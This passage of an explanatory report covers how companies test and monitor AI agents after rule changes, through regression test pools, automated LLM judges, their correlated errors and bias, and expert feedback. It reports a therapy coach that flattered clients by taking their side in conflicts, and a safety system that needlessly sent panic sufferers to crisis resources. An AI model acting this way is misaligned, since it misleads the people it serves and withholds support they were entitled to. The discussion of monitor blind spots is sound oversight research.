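The system adds the cases it has solved to a pool. Each later run samples half as many cases from the pool as there are current cases, with priority for pool cases linked to the edited skills. Shu and colleagues calculate the chance of catching a bad edit as 1 − (1 − α)ⁿ, where α is the share of a skill's old cases that the edit breaks and n is the number of those cases in the sample. If the edit breaks 10% of them and the sample includes 30, the chance of drawing at least one broken case is about 96%.

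However, the system can still accept an edit after drawing a broken case. With 210 current cases and 105 old ones, each category has about 105. If 84 of those passed at the start, four of them can start failing before the category drops below its floor. A company that never wants to repeat a certain mistake needs a stricter rule for that case, such as requiring it to pass every time.

BMO tested the pool by replaying four consecutive 15-day periods of production feedback, with 210 cases from each. After the fourth period, the version with the pool passed 84% of the cases from all four periods, and the version without it passed 70%. On 210 separate cases that neither version had used, the scores were 83% and 80%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So the pool helped the agent keep old fixes, but it may not have made the agent better at unfamiliar cases.

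The same kind of loss appears in tests of repeated rule changes. In *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026), a method called SkillBoost had the best score after the first update, then lost 0.382 after the second, almost all of its earlier gain. Testing it after only one change would have given a misleadingly good result.

Testing only the final answer isn't always enough. In the IBM study, 175 of 240 runs produced the right final numbers, but 162 of those failed another check, for example by leaving out a required step. An agent that reaches the right figure by the wrong method may get the next one wrong, though Vo and colleagues don't claim that every such failure was harmful.

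A passed test also applies only to the setup the company tested. When Vo and colleagues replaced one skill's instructions with a shorter version, GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell by 12.9 points in the Codex agent software and rose slightly in Claude Code. Companies should rerun their cases when they change the model or the software around it, even if the rules and skills stay the same.

### How well BMO's system did

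Shu and colleagues compared ESCROW with five alternatives on 210 cases that none of the methods had used for improvement. All ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The simplest alternative put the original policies in the prompt. Another used skills that a language model had written from the policies. The remaining methods, including AutoSkill, an earlier method for rewriting skills, tried to improve those skills. The table gives the percentage of cases each method passed.

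| Method | General | Hallucination | Special | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policies in the prompt | 58.6 | 4.3 | 0.0 | 21.0 |
| Skills written by a model | 65.7 | 4.3 | 0.0 | 23.3 |
| Same skills, edited by experts | 71.4 | 65.7 | 42.9 | 60.0 |
| One update using all the feedback | 74.3 | 71.4 | 51.4 | 65.7 |
| AutoSkill | 78.6 | 80.0 | 54.3 | 71.0 |
| ESCROW | 85.7 | 91.4 | 62.9 | 80.0 |

BMO categorised the test cases by the problems reviewers had found in an earlier agent's work, so the test contains many cases that similar agents are likely to fail. It also gives each category equal weight, although some come up more often than others in the bank's daily work. The low scores in the first two rows therefore don't mean that an ordinary agent gets four out of five mortgage documents wrong.

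The comparison with AutoSkill is more useful. ESCROW passed 28 cases that AutoSkill failed, and AutoSkill passed 9 that ESCROW failed. If the two were equally good, a split that uneven would occur only about 0.3% of the time. The comparison with human experts is harder to interpret because the experts didn't systematically rescore their edits. Experts who could rerun the cases after each edit might have done better than 60%.

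The scoring is also lenient for every method, because a case counts as passed if any of three attempts succeeds, while a deployed agent normally gives one answer. With a single attempt, ESCROW's lead over AutoSkill grew to 14 points, but its success rate can be no higher than 80% and is probably lower. Even with three attempts, ESCROW failed 26 of the 70 special cases.

It's less clear how much the admission rule contributed. In a smaller experiment, the system passed 76.2% of cases with the 5% tolerance, 74.8% with no tolerance and 74.3% with no effective limit. Those gaps are only three and four cases out of 210, which could easily be due to chance. The rule blocked four of nine candidates in that experiment, each of which had improved the total but done worse in one category. A bank may want to prevent such declines even if the overall pass rate doesn't rise.

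Nobody outside BMO can repeat the main test, because the documents and policies are private. Shu and colleagues also ran a public benchmark of airline and retail customer service. ESCROW passed 24 of 25 airline cases, one more than AutoSkill, and tied with the single update on the retail cases. These sets are too small to show much about which method is better.

### When the test has the wrong answer

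Old test cases help only while their expected answers are right. Suppose 6 of the 42 special cases that passed at the start depend on a rule that changed on 1 March. A perfect edit makes the agent follow the new rule, so it fails all six tests, which still expect the old answers. The category falls to 36 passes, below the 40 it needs, so the system rejects the edit and the agent keeps following the old rule.

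Old cases can also do damage earlier, when a model rewrites a skill. BMO's system shows the model solved cases as examples of behaviour to preserve. If one of them contains the old rule, the model may restore it. The amended policy has also produced new test cases, so the old and new cases may require opposite answers to the same question. Shu and colleagues describe no procedure for retiring a case.

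The usual advice on regression testing doesn't solve this either. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) recommends rerunning a frozen set of tests whenever the model, prompts or documents change, using "the same oracles as in the original tests". An oracle is whatever determines the right answer. Keeping it fixed makes sense when a company switches models, because the law hasn't changed. But if the documents changed because the law did, the correct new answer will fail the frozen tests.

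As with the tariff tests, dating the affected cases is usually better than retiring them. The screenshot example could become three tests that use the same application and differ only in when the lender made its decision:

| Decision date | Expected answer on the screenshot | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 20 February | Accept | The new law is not yet in force |
| 10 March | Accept | The company interprets "reasonable steps" to include it |
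| 20 June | Reject | The regulator has published guidance against it |

The second test is valid only if the June guidance doesn't affect earlier decisions. Someone with legal authority in the company has to confirm that, and the record should include their name.

*Enabling Self-Improving Agents to Learn at Test Time With Human-In-The-Loop Guidance* (2025) describes a record format for experts' knowledge that would also suit test cases. Each item has the date it was added, the date someone last validated it, a status of valid, potentially outdated or superseded, and optionally a link to its replacement. The "potentially outdated" status is useful just after a rule is amended, when a company knows that a case may be wrong but an expert hasn't checked it. The company could leave such cases out of the pass rate until an expert has checked them, so that they don't lead it to reject a correct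 edit or accept a bad one.

Affected cases should be fairly easy to find at BMO, since each skill links to a policy clause and each case links to the skills it depends on. A change to a clause could therefore mark every connected case as potentially outdated. The four-round test used 840 cases, so if an amendment affected 2% of them, an expert would have about 17 to check.

Another option is to calculate the expected answer each time the test runs. Vo and colleagues use a separate program to fetch current data and work out what the agent should have found. Fixed expected values would have been wrong in 80 of 120 runs for one of the two agent skills they tested, but would have worked for the other because its values varied so little.

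A test that looks up current values handles changes in numbers better than changes in method. In April 2026, a test that looked up the metals tariff automatically would still have calculated the wrong bills if it applied the new rate by the old method. And if the test and the agent read the same outdated tariff table, the test will pass the agent's wrong answer.

Writing an expected answer can also show that nobody has decided what the right answer is. In one of the IBM tests, the expected answer was zero when the system could not divide a computer's memory among several applications, but a tool sometimes returned the computer's total memory. The instructions didn't say which was right. When a legal requirement is new, a disagreement like this may be the first sign that the company needs an interpretation of it.

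A company can't cover every rule this way. BMO's policies contain thousands of requirements, and the cost of evaluation currently limits the system to a few hundred cases at a time. Many requirements probably have no test in a given run, so passing doesn't show whether the agent follows them.

### Approval, release and undoing a change

*Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026), a case study of the instructions given to coding agents, recommends that every edit pass both a regression check and human approval. The two catch different mistakes. A person reading a revised payslip skill is unlikely to foresee its effect on tax forms, while a test based on a misreading of the law will pass a skill that contains the same misreading.

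Agent Gym's designers suggest that, in some cases, a senior manager also approve a correction rule after the expert has approved it. At BMO, a compliance officer can approve each edit, but Shu and colleagues also say the system redeploys skills automatically, so whether an officer has to approve a change seems to depend on how the bank sets up the system.

The approver needs to see changes to the tests as well as to the skill. Otherwise, a developer whose edit fails a test could change the expected answer so that it passes. Zhou recommends separating the people who build a system from those who test it and the experts who judge the content. For a rule change, that would mean a developer can propose a new expected answer, but someone else has to accept it.

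Zhou also suggests running a new version alongside the old one without acting on its output, or releasing it to a small group first. These methods work well for improvements that can wait, but a legal change has a fixed start date. If a law changes on 1 March and a lender gives the new version to only 10% of applicants that day, the other 90% get decisions under the old law. The lender has to run the trial before the law changes, using test applications dated after the change, and then switch everyone to the new version on 1 March.

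Undoing a change has a similar problem. Both designs keep earlier versions, and Agent Gym can switch off a single correction rule. Restoring an earlier version is a sensible repair if the law hasn't changed since that version. But if an edit for a law that takes effect on 1 March goes wrong on 2 March, restoring the earlier version brings back the superseded rule. It would be safer to send the affected applications to staff while the company fixes the edit.

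The correction also doesn't change earlier decisions. If the law changed on 1 March and the agent began following it on 11 March, the company still has to check ten days of decisions. It can find the affected applicants much faster if it has recorded which version of the skill the agent used for each decision.

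## What can automated scores detect, and what do they miss?

Every correction described so far depends on somebody noticing an error, and people read only a small part of an agent's work. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar, 2026) reports that contact centre reviewers typically check fewer than 5% of calls. Software can score every call, but an automated score can stay high for weeks after a rule change has made some answers wrong.

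### Five kinds of score

The simplest score compares the agent's answer with an expert's reference answer. If the answer is a single figure, ordinary software can do this, as in the French tax test. For longer answers, a language model can compare the two texts. *Advancing Risk and Quality Assurance* (Hillebrand, Berger and colleagues, 2025) describes a chatbot that the accounting firm PwC developed with the research institute Fraunhofer IAIS and uses in Germany. It answers employees' questions about professional rules, such as which tax services an auditor may not sell to certain clients. Thirteen experts wrote 124 test questions with answers. GPT-4o scored the chatbot's answers from 0 to 5, with instructions to look for contradictions of the expert's answer and to deduct only slightly for missing detail.

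Retrieval measures check whether the search found the text needed to answer the question. In the PwC test, GPT-4o also compared the retrieved passages with those the experts had expected. The best version of the chatbot averaged 3.79 for its answers and 2.90 for its passages, which suggests that it often gave an acceptable answer from incomplete or cluttered search results.

Task completion measures whether the agent finished the job, for example by issuing a refund or submitting a form. Customer satisfaction is usually a rating the customer gives afterwards.

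An automated judge is a language model that scores another model's output against written criteria, called a rubric. A contact centre's rubric might include the question "Did the agent acknowledge the customer's concern?" The judge doesn't need a reference answer, so it can score live conversations that nobody anticipated.

Automated scores can cover every conversation, arrive almost at once, and apply the same written criteria to each case. If a new release breaks a payroll tool, the completion rate will drop that morning, long before a monthly sample reaches a reviewer. Companies can also use low scores to choose which cases their experts read. Human reviewers make errors too, so they are not a perfect alternative.

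Automated scores also make large comparisons practical. Hillebrand and colleagues ran 17 versions of their chatbot five times each on all 124 questions, producing 10,540 answers, while experts graded 124 answers. Small differences in score are easy to overinterpret, though. The last feature added to the winning version raised the average answer score from 3.76 to 3.79, and scores varied by about that much between runs of the same version.

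### Why the score can stay high after a rule change

Suppose a country lets people earn €1,000 a year in rent tax-free, then cuts this allowance to €600 from 1 January. On 10 January, a customer asks the agent how much of the €900 in rent she will earn this year is taxable. The correct answer is €300, but the agent still uses the old allowance and tells her that none of it is.

| Score | What the company compares the answer with | Old answer: nothing is taxable | Correct answer: €300 is taxable |
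|---|---|---|---|
| Reference answer | An expert's answer from November | Match | Mismatch |
| Retrieval | A list of expected pages, including last year's guide | Page found | Page missing |
| Task completion | Whether the agent answered the question | Complete | Complete |
| Customer satisfaction | The customer's rating | 5 out of 5 | 3 out of 5 |
| Automated judge | A rubric that mentions the €1,000 allowance | Pass | Fail |

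The wrong answer scores higher on four of the five measures and ties on the fifth. As with outdated regression tests, a company that corrected only the agent would see its scores fall.

Updating the reference answer and the rubric may not be enough, because the judge may have learned the old allowance in training. If the rubric says only that answers must follow current tax law, the judge has to supply the figure itself. The judge may disregard even an explicit figure. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* cites work in which judges often ignored a reference answer that was wrong. That would help if the reference were out of date and the judge had learned the new law, but a judge trained on the old law may treat the updated reference as wrong.

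The problem could be worse if the judge and the agent use related models. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical uses, warns that a GPT-based judge may give high scores to GPT-written clinical text because both models miss the same errors. PwC's chatbot and its judge both ran on GPT-4o.

An automated judge can be very good at finding wrong answers when it has a correct reference. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) tested this on questions about statutes, giving the judge an official answer to each. Human raters considered 28.0% of GPT-4o's answers incorrect, and the judge rejected nearly all of these, wrongly passing only 0.9% of the total. But it was too strict, and also rejected answers that the raters had accepted (10.8% of the total), often because they were accurate but not specific enough. The raters were two of the paper's authors, who needed no legal expertise because they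 had the official answers too.

An overall pass rate can obscure a group of related errors even if the automated judge catches every one. In the earlier example of an agent that gives 10,000 answers a day, 200 touched a changed rule and 120 of those were wrong. Catching all 120 would lower the overall pass rate by only 1.2 percentage points, perhaps from 93.0% to 91.8%, which a company could mistake for normal variation. Among the 200 affected answers, the failure rate would be 60%. Companies should therefore score answers that touch a changed rule separately for a few weeks.

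### Can a judge tell that a document has been replaced?

An LLM judge could also check whether the document an agent cites is still in force. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* tested this with internet standards, known as RFCs, instead of laws. The official index of RFCs records which document replaced which, so the researchers didn't have to decide the right answers themselves. For example, RFC 6342 replaced RFC 6312 in August 2011, a month after RFC 6312 came out, and both have the same title.

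The researchers used 48 cases in which a new document replaced an old one. For each case, they wrote a wrong answer that cites the old document for a date after it was replaced, and matched it with three correct answers. The first correct answer cites the new document. The second cites the old document for a date when it was still current. The third cites a different old document that a newer one has updated but not replaced, so it is still valid.

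The test includes correct answers to identify judges that flag anything old. In a pilot, a Qwen model wrongly flagged 43 of the 48 answers that were correct for their date. It also caught 42 of the 48 wrong answers, about as many as the leading models, so its catch rate alone would have made it look like a good judge.

The main test used four judges: GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemma 4 26B, a smaller open model. They saw the titles, dates and summaries of both documents, but no summary sentence stating that one had replaced the other. An error counted as caught only if the judge gave as its reason that a later document had replaced the one cited.

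From the texts alone, GPT-5.5 caught 46 of the 48 errors, Gemini 43, Claude 37 and Gemma 31. Each also wrongly flagged 6 to 9 of the 48 documents that were updated but still valid. When the researchers added the cited document's status from the official index, Gemma caught 47 errors and the others all 48, and most of the false alarms disappeared. But ordinary software that looks up the status in that index catches all 48 with no false alarms, so the models added nothing to this check.

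A judge would be more useful if it could find replacements that are missing from the record. To test whether judges could do this, the researchers deleted half the replacements from the record, so that it listed 24 replaced documents as "in force". A lookup can't catch any of these. The table shows how many the judges caught with each way of presenting the record.

| Judge | No record | "In force" | "No replacement recorded" | "In force", as an unverified note | "In force", with a warning that the record is incomplete |
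|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

All four judges did much worse with the incomplete record than with no record, although they had the same texts in both cases. In most of the misses, the judge passed the answer without raising any problems. The result held when the researchers deleted a different random half, which shared 12 documents with the first.

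More careful wording helped only partly. The accurate phrase "No replacement recorded" didn't lead the judges to catch the errors they had started missing. The warning led three of the judges to catch nearly all of them again, but it also brought back most of their false alarms on valid documents. These judges seem to have gone from trusting the record to ignoring it, instead of weighing it against the texts. When the judges could report a conflict between the record and the texts, Gemini did so for 14 of the 24 errors and Claude for none.

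A company could instead run the lookup and the judge separately, without showing the judge the record, and send an answer to staff if either one flags it. The study didn't test this, but its counts are enough to work out the result. With the incomplete record, the lookup catches 24 of the 48 errors. GPT-5.5 and Gemini each caught 23 of the other 24 from the texts alone, so either model combined with the lookup would have caught 47. When the models relied on the incomplete record, GPT-5.5 caught 33 and Gemini caught 25. Running the checks separately would have raised false alarms on 8 of the 48 updated documents with GPT-5.5 and 6 with Gemini.

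Models may catch fewer errors in law than they did in this test. New RFCs often repeat the title and much of the summary of the ones they replace, which makes the connection between them easy to see. In the 15 cases where the title had clearly changed, GPT-5.5 still caught 13 errors from the texts, but Claude caught 7 and Gemma 2. The test also covered only whole documents, whereas a legislature may amend one clause and leave the rest of a law in force.

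The researchers had first tried the test on Indian rules for rooftop solar panels, with seven judges. No official record of amendments existed, so they used AI to extract one and to help build the answer key. People who checked the key reached a different outcome in 18 of 60 cases. They accepted only 23 of the 40 supposedly correct answers they examined. The key was often based on one clause and missed another that also decided the case, sometimes in a newer document. The researchers therefore don't use the seven judges' scores as evidence, and others shouldn't either. The failure is a warning for any company that plans to have a model write its reference answers.

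### How closely judges agree with experts

Hillebrand and colleagues compared GPT-4o's scores with experts' scores for 124 of the chatbot's responses and found a correlation of 0.70, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none. They give no margin of error, but if the responses are independent, the standard calculation puts the true value between about 0.60 and 0.78.

Squaring 0.70 gives 0.49, so the judge's scores account for about half of the variation in the experts' scores. Suppose the experts' scores typically differ from their average by 1 point. A prediction based on the judge's score would still typically be off by

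√(1 − 0.70²) ≈ 0.71 points

The automated judge is modestly more accurate than guessing the average score every time. That is enough to justify using it to compare versions of a chatbot over many answers, as long as its errors don't favour one version, but not enough to justify trusting its score for any single answer.

A correlation also doesn't show whether the judge scores answers too high. If the judge gave every answer exactly one point more than the experts did, the correlation would be a perfect 1. So a company can't conclude from a correlation of 0.70 that an answer with a score of 4 is good enough to send to a customer.

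It is also hard to tell from the figure how many bad answers the judge would find. If both sets of scores followed a bell curve, the judge's lowest-scoring tenth would contain slightly under half of the experts' lowest-scoring tenth. Reviewers who read the judge's lowest tenth would find almost five times as many of the worst answers as they would in a random tenth, so the judge is a reasonable way to choose cases for review. But they would still miss more than half of the worst answers.

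Most importantly for live monitoring, GPT-4o had the experts' reference answers when it scored responses. A new question from an employee has no reference answer, so GPT-4o may agree less with experts on such questions. The 0.70 figure also does not measure how well GPT-4o would judge answers after a rule change.

Other legal work gives similar or lower figures. *AppellateGen* (2026), a benchmark for writing appeal judgments, had four legal experts check an automated judge on 50 cases. Rank correlations between the automated judge and the experts went from 0.45 for factual consistency to 0.77 for the verdict. Their kappa was 0.45 on predicting whether the appeal court would change the earlier decision. Kappa measures agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The paper calls this result "substantial", but by the usual convention it is moderate.

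*Who judges the judges?* (Dussert, 2026) presents GOVLLM, a free monitoring tool in which small language models check answers against criteria based on European and French rules, such as data protection and transparency. Dussert tested four models on 49 cases, asking four yes-or-no questions per case in three different orders. Average agreement with the expected answers ranged from 51.5% to 69.1%. The worst model did little better than guessing, which would give about 50%.

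Dussert wrote the expected answers from official guidance, and experts haven't validated them yet, so these figures don't measure agreement with experts. The sample is also small, and she estimates that the result for a single criterion could be off by about 30 percentage points in either direction. Larger models might well do better.

Two of her findings are still useful to anyone setting up a judge. Changing the order of the questions lowered the best model's agreement on data protection from 77.5% to 52.5%, so a company should test a judge with its exact final prompt. The worst model's explanations matched its scores 93% of the time, but the scores were often wrong, so a sensible-sounding explanation is weak evidence that a score is right.

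### Adding more judges

Dussert suggests using several judges and sending a case to a person when they disagree. This could help with ambiguous cases, but it works poorly when all the judges make the same mistake. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often that happens. Among ten judges, the average correlation between any two judges' errors was 0.21. That sounds low, but the usual formula for the number of independent judges they are worth gives

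10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

which matches the paper's own estimate. The most accurate judges shared even more of their errors, including judges from different companies. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found something similar when it looked at 84 errors that one judge had made with high confidence. The median score of three other judges repeated the same wrong answer in 73 of them.

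A rule change is close to the worst case for a panel of judges. If all ten learned the old allowance and nobody has supplied the new one, their errors on that question will be almost perfectly correlated. With a correlation of 1, the formula gives 10 ÷ 10 = 1, so ten judges provide no more information than one. They will also agree with each other, so a system that refers cases to human reviewers only when judges disagree won't refer this one.

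### When a name changes the verdict

Judges can also react to details that have nothing to do with the criteria. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues, who work at the contact-centre software company Observe.AI, tested 18 models on 3,000 real transcripts of conversations between customers and human employees. They made pairs of transcripts that differed in one irrelevant detail, such as the employee's name, and asked the models the same yes-or-no questions about both. The flip rate is the share of pairs in which the verdict changed:

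flip rate = pairs with different verdicts ÷ all pairs

Averaged over all the details varied, the share of verdicts that flipped ranged from 5.4% for the most consistent model to 13.0% for the least. Changing only the employee's name to suggest a different ethnicity flipped about 6% of verdicts on average, and changing the name and pronouns to suggest a different gender flipped about 7%. These scores can affect an employee's pay and promotion, so even a flip rate of a few per cent matters.

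A flip rate measures how often verdicts change but not in which direction, so these figures don't prove that the models favour one group. Models also sometimes give different verdicts on identical transcripts, so the name itself probably causes fewer than 6% of verdicts to change. A company can measure this inconsistency by scoring some unchanged transcripts twice.

Information about past performance had a larger effect, with flip rates of up to 16.4%. A company that shows its judge an AI agent's previous scores could have the same problem, because a good record might make the judge more lenient just after a rule change. Leaving those scores out would be safer than telling the judge to disregard them. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* cites an experiment in which such an instruction failed to remove the effect of earlier scores, and Mayilvaghanan and colleagues found that telling the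 models to be fair made their verdicts only slightly more consistent.

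## What does written feedback from experts add?

An automated judge can score every answer, but somebody still has to work out why a score is low. An expert who reads the answer can often write that down. In the rent example, the agent told a customer that none of her €900 was taxable because it still used last year's allowance. Suppose a tax adviser reviews that answer, gives it 2 out of 5 and adds a note:

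> €300 is taxable. The agent used last year's €1,000 allowance because last year's guide was the only page it found, but the allowance has been €600 since 1 January. The agent also told her she didn't need to file a return, so she could face a penalty. She owns the flat with her sister, and we haven't decided whether each owner gets the full allowance. We should replace the guide and refer joint owners to staff until the tax team decides.

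| What the note adds | In this case | What the company can do |
|---|---|---|
| The cause | The search found only last year's guide | Repair the document store and leave the prompt alone |
| The missing fact | The allowance is €600 from 1 January | Correct the reference answer and add a dated test |
| A disputed reading | Joint owners may or may not each get the full allowance | Ask the tax team for an interpretation |
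| A harm that no criterion names | The customer may pay a penalty for not filing | Contact her and look for others who got the same advice |
| The remedy | A new guide, and joint owners sent to staff | Start on both the same day |

An arithmetic slip or a misread question could also lead to a score of 2, and a new guide would fix neither. But the adviser can only describe what she sees. If her screen shows the answer without the pages the agent retrieved, she has to guess the cause, and an engineer who trusts her guess may fix the wrong part.

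Experts can give some feedback by ticking a box on a form. A box for "outdated source" records the cause of an error as well as a written comment would, and the results are easier to count. Written feedback matters most for problems that nobody thought to put on the form.

### Needless crisis warnings, and a coach that took sides

Grow Therapy, a US company that connects patients with more than 25,000 licensed clinicians, also offers its clients an AI coach to talk to between therapy sessions. Scult, Havlik and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health*, describe how clinicians reviewed the coach's work over about ten months and 352,649 conversations. The clinicians applied professional standards and the company's own limits on what a coach should do, so the case does not involve a change in the law. It is useful because it links particular findings to particular repairs.

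One language model writes the coach's replies. A second checks each message from the client for signs of danger, such as suicidal thoughts or a medical emergency. If it detects a serious risk, the software pauses the conversation, shows crisis resources and alerts the client's therapist. Another model scores every conversation on qualities such as empathy, safety and effectiveness.

Psychologists and social workers then review a selection of conversations, giving priority to those in which a safety event occurred. Low-scoring and unusually long conversations are also more likely to be selected, and a random sample of unflagged ones serves as a baseline. The clinicians confirmed problems in flagged conversations about four times as often as in unflagged ones.

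Scult and colleagues write that the flags captured "a substantial proportion of quality concerns", but that depends on how many conversations the model flags, which they don't report. If it flags a share f of them, and these are four times as likely to be poor, the flagged group contains this share of all the poor conversations:

4f ÷ (1 + 3f)

If the model flags 20% of conversations, it catches half of the poor ones. If it flags 5%, it catches only 17% of them, and reviewers have to rely mainly on the random sample to find the rest.

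Clinicians noticed that the safety system was unnecessarily sending some clients to crisis resources when they described symptoms of panic. A count of interruptions could not have revealed this, because it includes both needless and justified ones. The company adjusted the thresholds, and Scult and colleagues say that a later evaluation found fewer needless interruptions and no loss in the detection of genuine concerns.

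They give no figures for either result. The second is harder to establish because genuine emergencies are rare. If the evaluation included 50 and the system caught them all, the true miss rate could still be almost 6% at the 95% confidence level.

The clinicians also found that the coach sided with clients in conflicts with other people. It accepted their descriptions of a friend or partner when it should have helped them think about their own part in the quarrel. The company traced some of this to the coach's memory. Over many turns, the client's view of the conflict accumulated in the text the model received, and the model increasingly echoed it. The company gave the model less of the earlier conversation, and a later evaluation found a "measurable improvement" in its score for avoiding sycophancy, again without a figure.

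Grow Therapy already tests for sycophancy, so a low score might have revealed it. The clinicians also noted in their review that it appeared in conversations about conflicts, which helped narrow the search for a cause. Other scores could even have hidden the problem. The company reports that clients' language became more positive or hopeful by the end of 61.9% of conversations, but a client may well leave in a better mood after hearing that her friend is entirely to blame.

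The repair may have made the coach more likely to miss risks that emerge over the course of a conversation, because it sees less of what was said earlier. In one of the company's tests before launch, for example, a simulated client asks for help with anxiety and only gradually reveals that he is taking more medication than his doctor prescribed. Scult and colleagues don't report whether they checked for this problem.

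Three of the five authors work for Grow Therapy, a fourth advises it, and the fifth is collaborating with it on research. They publish none of the clinicians' notes, so outsiders can't tell how much the clinicians wrote about each problem and how much the engineers worked out themselves. The company also recalibrates its scoring model based on what clinicians find. A better score after a repair could therefore partly reflect a change in the scoring.

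### Airbnb's four kinds of feedback

Airbnb has published more numbers. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-in-the-Loop*, report a pilot in which support staff gave feedback while they were serving customers. (The "agent" in the title is a human employee.) For each message, the software looked up documents and suggested two replies. The employee then recorded:

- which reply was better, and by how much
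- whether they used a suggested reply, with their reasons in free text
- whether the documents behind the replies were relevant
- what knowledge was missing, such as a policy they relied on that the software hadn't found

Forty employees recorded feedback on more than 5,000 cases. They worked on a messaging channel where customers expect an answer within hours, so they had some time to spare. Airbnb used the feedback to retrain the models that find documents, rank them and write replies. Each update took weeks, compared with three months under the previous method, in which people annotated old cases in spreadsheets and a labelling tool.

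In the table, recall is the share of relevant documents that appear in the first 75 search results, and precision is the share of the first eight results that are relevant. All scores run from 0 to 1.

| Measure | Before | After offline annotation | After live feedback | Live feedback compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.634 | 0.670 | 0.708 | +11.7% |
| Precision | 0.357 | 0.394 | 0.410 | +14.8% |
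| Helpfulness of replies | 0.658 | 0.691 | 0.713 | +8.4% |
| Correct citations | 0.097 | 0.112 | 0.134 | +38.1% |
| Correctness of replies | 0.851 | 0.868 | 0.882 | +3.6% |

Staff also adopted the software's replies 4.5% more often, though the paper doesn't give the adoption rates. The percentages are relative, so recall rose by about seven percentage points.

The offline column matters most for judging the live feedback, because it shows that retraining on the old kind of annotation already produced about half of the gain in recall, 60% of the gain in helpfulness and 70% of the gain in precision. The test cases also came from the live feedback, so they may have favoured the models trained on it.

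Much of the remaining advantage of live feedback may come from an automated filter, a language model that discarded inconsistent or unreliable-looking feedback before training. When Zhao and colleagues switched the filter off, recall, precision and citation scores fell to 0.670, 0.394 and 0.112, the same as with offline annotation. Unfiltered live feedback therefore had no measurable advantage for search, although it still led to slightly more helpful and correct replies.

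None of the gain can be confidently credited to the written reasons, because Zhao and colleagues never compared models trained with and without them. They varied only the filter, the timing of feedback and the choice of preference data. The search and ranking models learned mainly from labels on documents, so the reasons probably explain little of the improvement in recall and precision. The reasons may have helped the model that writes replies. Zhao and colleagues say they support its improvement, but mention only the choices between replies when describing its training.

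Of the four kinds of feedback, the record of missing knowledge is closest to a note about a rule change. Reviewers agreed with 76.5% of these entries when staff made them during the conversation, compared with 63.9% when staff made them afterwards. Delay made little difference to the other three kinds. Someone who has just looked up a policy for a customer can name it, but an hour later may have forgotten that it wasn't among the documents supplied.

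The median times for the four feedback steps add up to just under six minutes per case, or about an hour a day for the 11 cases that each employee typically annotated. Averages that exclude extreme values give ten minutes per case and almost two hours a day. Zhao and colleagues say that participants remained as productive as their coworkers, but warn of fatigue over longer periods.

### Feedback when a case passes to a person

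A company can also collect feedback when the agent gives up and a person takes over, since that person has to understand the case anyway. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-in-the-Loop*, describe such a system at a financial platform, where customers ask about matters such as trading fees and blocked withdrawals. The employee who takes over sees the conversation, the agent's attempted answer, up to 50 help articles that the search had found, and any business rules that the software had matched to the case. The employee then marks the evidence, and the system sorts the case by what needs repair:

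| What the employee finds | What the company changes |
|---|---|
| The right article was there but ranked too low | The model that ranks articles |
| A business rule misled the agent | The conditions for applying that rule |
| The evidence was good but the agent chose badly | The model that makes the final choice |
| No article covered the question | The search or the help articles |

This is mostly structured labelling with little prose, but it records the cause of an error, which is one of the most useful parts of a written note. In a separate analysis of 309 past questions, Wu and colleagues found that the search returned the right article among its top 50 results for 97% of questions, but the ranking model put it first for only 56%. Replacing the language model that made the final choice with GPT-4o changed accuracy by less than one percentage point. Knowing the cause matters because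 a company that knew only its overall score might well have paid for a bigger model.

In a test of 200 conversations, repairing the ranking and then the final choice raised the share that were fully correct from 86.5% to 92.5%. That is a difference of 12 conversations, and Wu and colleagues don't claim it is statistically significant. They trained on curated past cases and don't separately measure the effect of the feedback at handoff. After launch, reviewers judged 1,508 conversations from each system and rated 89.5% of the new system's correct, compared with 79.0% of the old system's. The two systems served different entry points, so their customers may have had different questions.

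Feedback at handoff covers only conversations that reach a person, which is a more serious gap when rules change. The customer with €900 in rent likes her answer, so she has no reason to ask for a human, and no employee marks the old guide as out of date.

### Standards that move while people read

Written feedback also records the standard a reviewer applied, and that standard can change. Shankar and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, call this change criteria drift. They watched nine software practitioners with experience of language models use a tool that helps people write automatic checks for a model's output. The model's task was to pick out well-known people and organisations from 100 tweets. Participants graded its outputs with a thumbs up or down, and the tool looked for checks that matched their grades.

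Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a kind of bad output they hadn't foreseen, and the same five also reinterpreted existing criteria. Two participants began by rejecting any answer that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing how often the model included other items, they wanted to require only that most of the items be proper nouns. One of these two also mentioned twice giving a bad grade to be consistent with earlier grades, not because the output seemed bad.

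Graders need criteria, but they have to grade to discover them, so it is hard to write a complete rubric before anyone has read the agent's work. The study was small, and its participants spent at most 40 minutes on the tool. They were developers judging tweets, not experts applying rules.

Later papers differ on how far to welcome this drift in criteria. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) presents Attune, a tool that allows it and builds scoring criteria from the outputs people read. The paper adds that people need to compare outputs with different scores to see which criteria separate them. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) is more cautious. In its study, experts and lay users wrote criteria before and after seeing outputs, and after seeing them, the experts tended to add points about formatting and readability. According to the paper, such changes may be real improvements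 or reactions to the particular outputs on the screen, and they are more worrying in experts, who had already set criteria from their professional knowledge.

The caution seems right for regulated work. Loosening a criterion from "all" to "most" does no harm with tweets, but a reviewer who has seen an agent accept fifty banking-app screenshots as proof of income may start to regard them as normal, even though neither the law nor the lender's interpretation of it has changed. It makes sense to add a criterion when a new type of error appears, but not to relax one just because the agent routinely fails to meet it.

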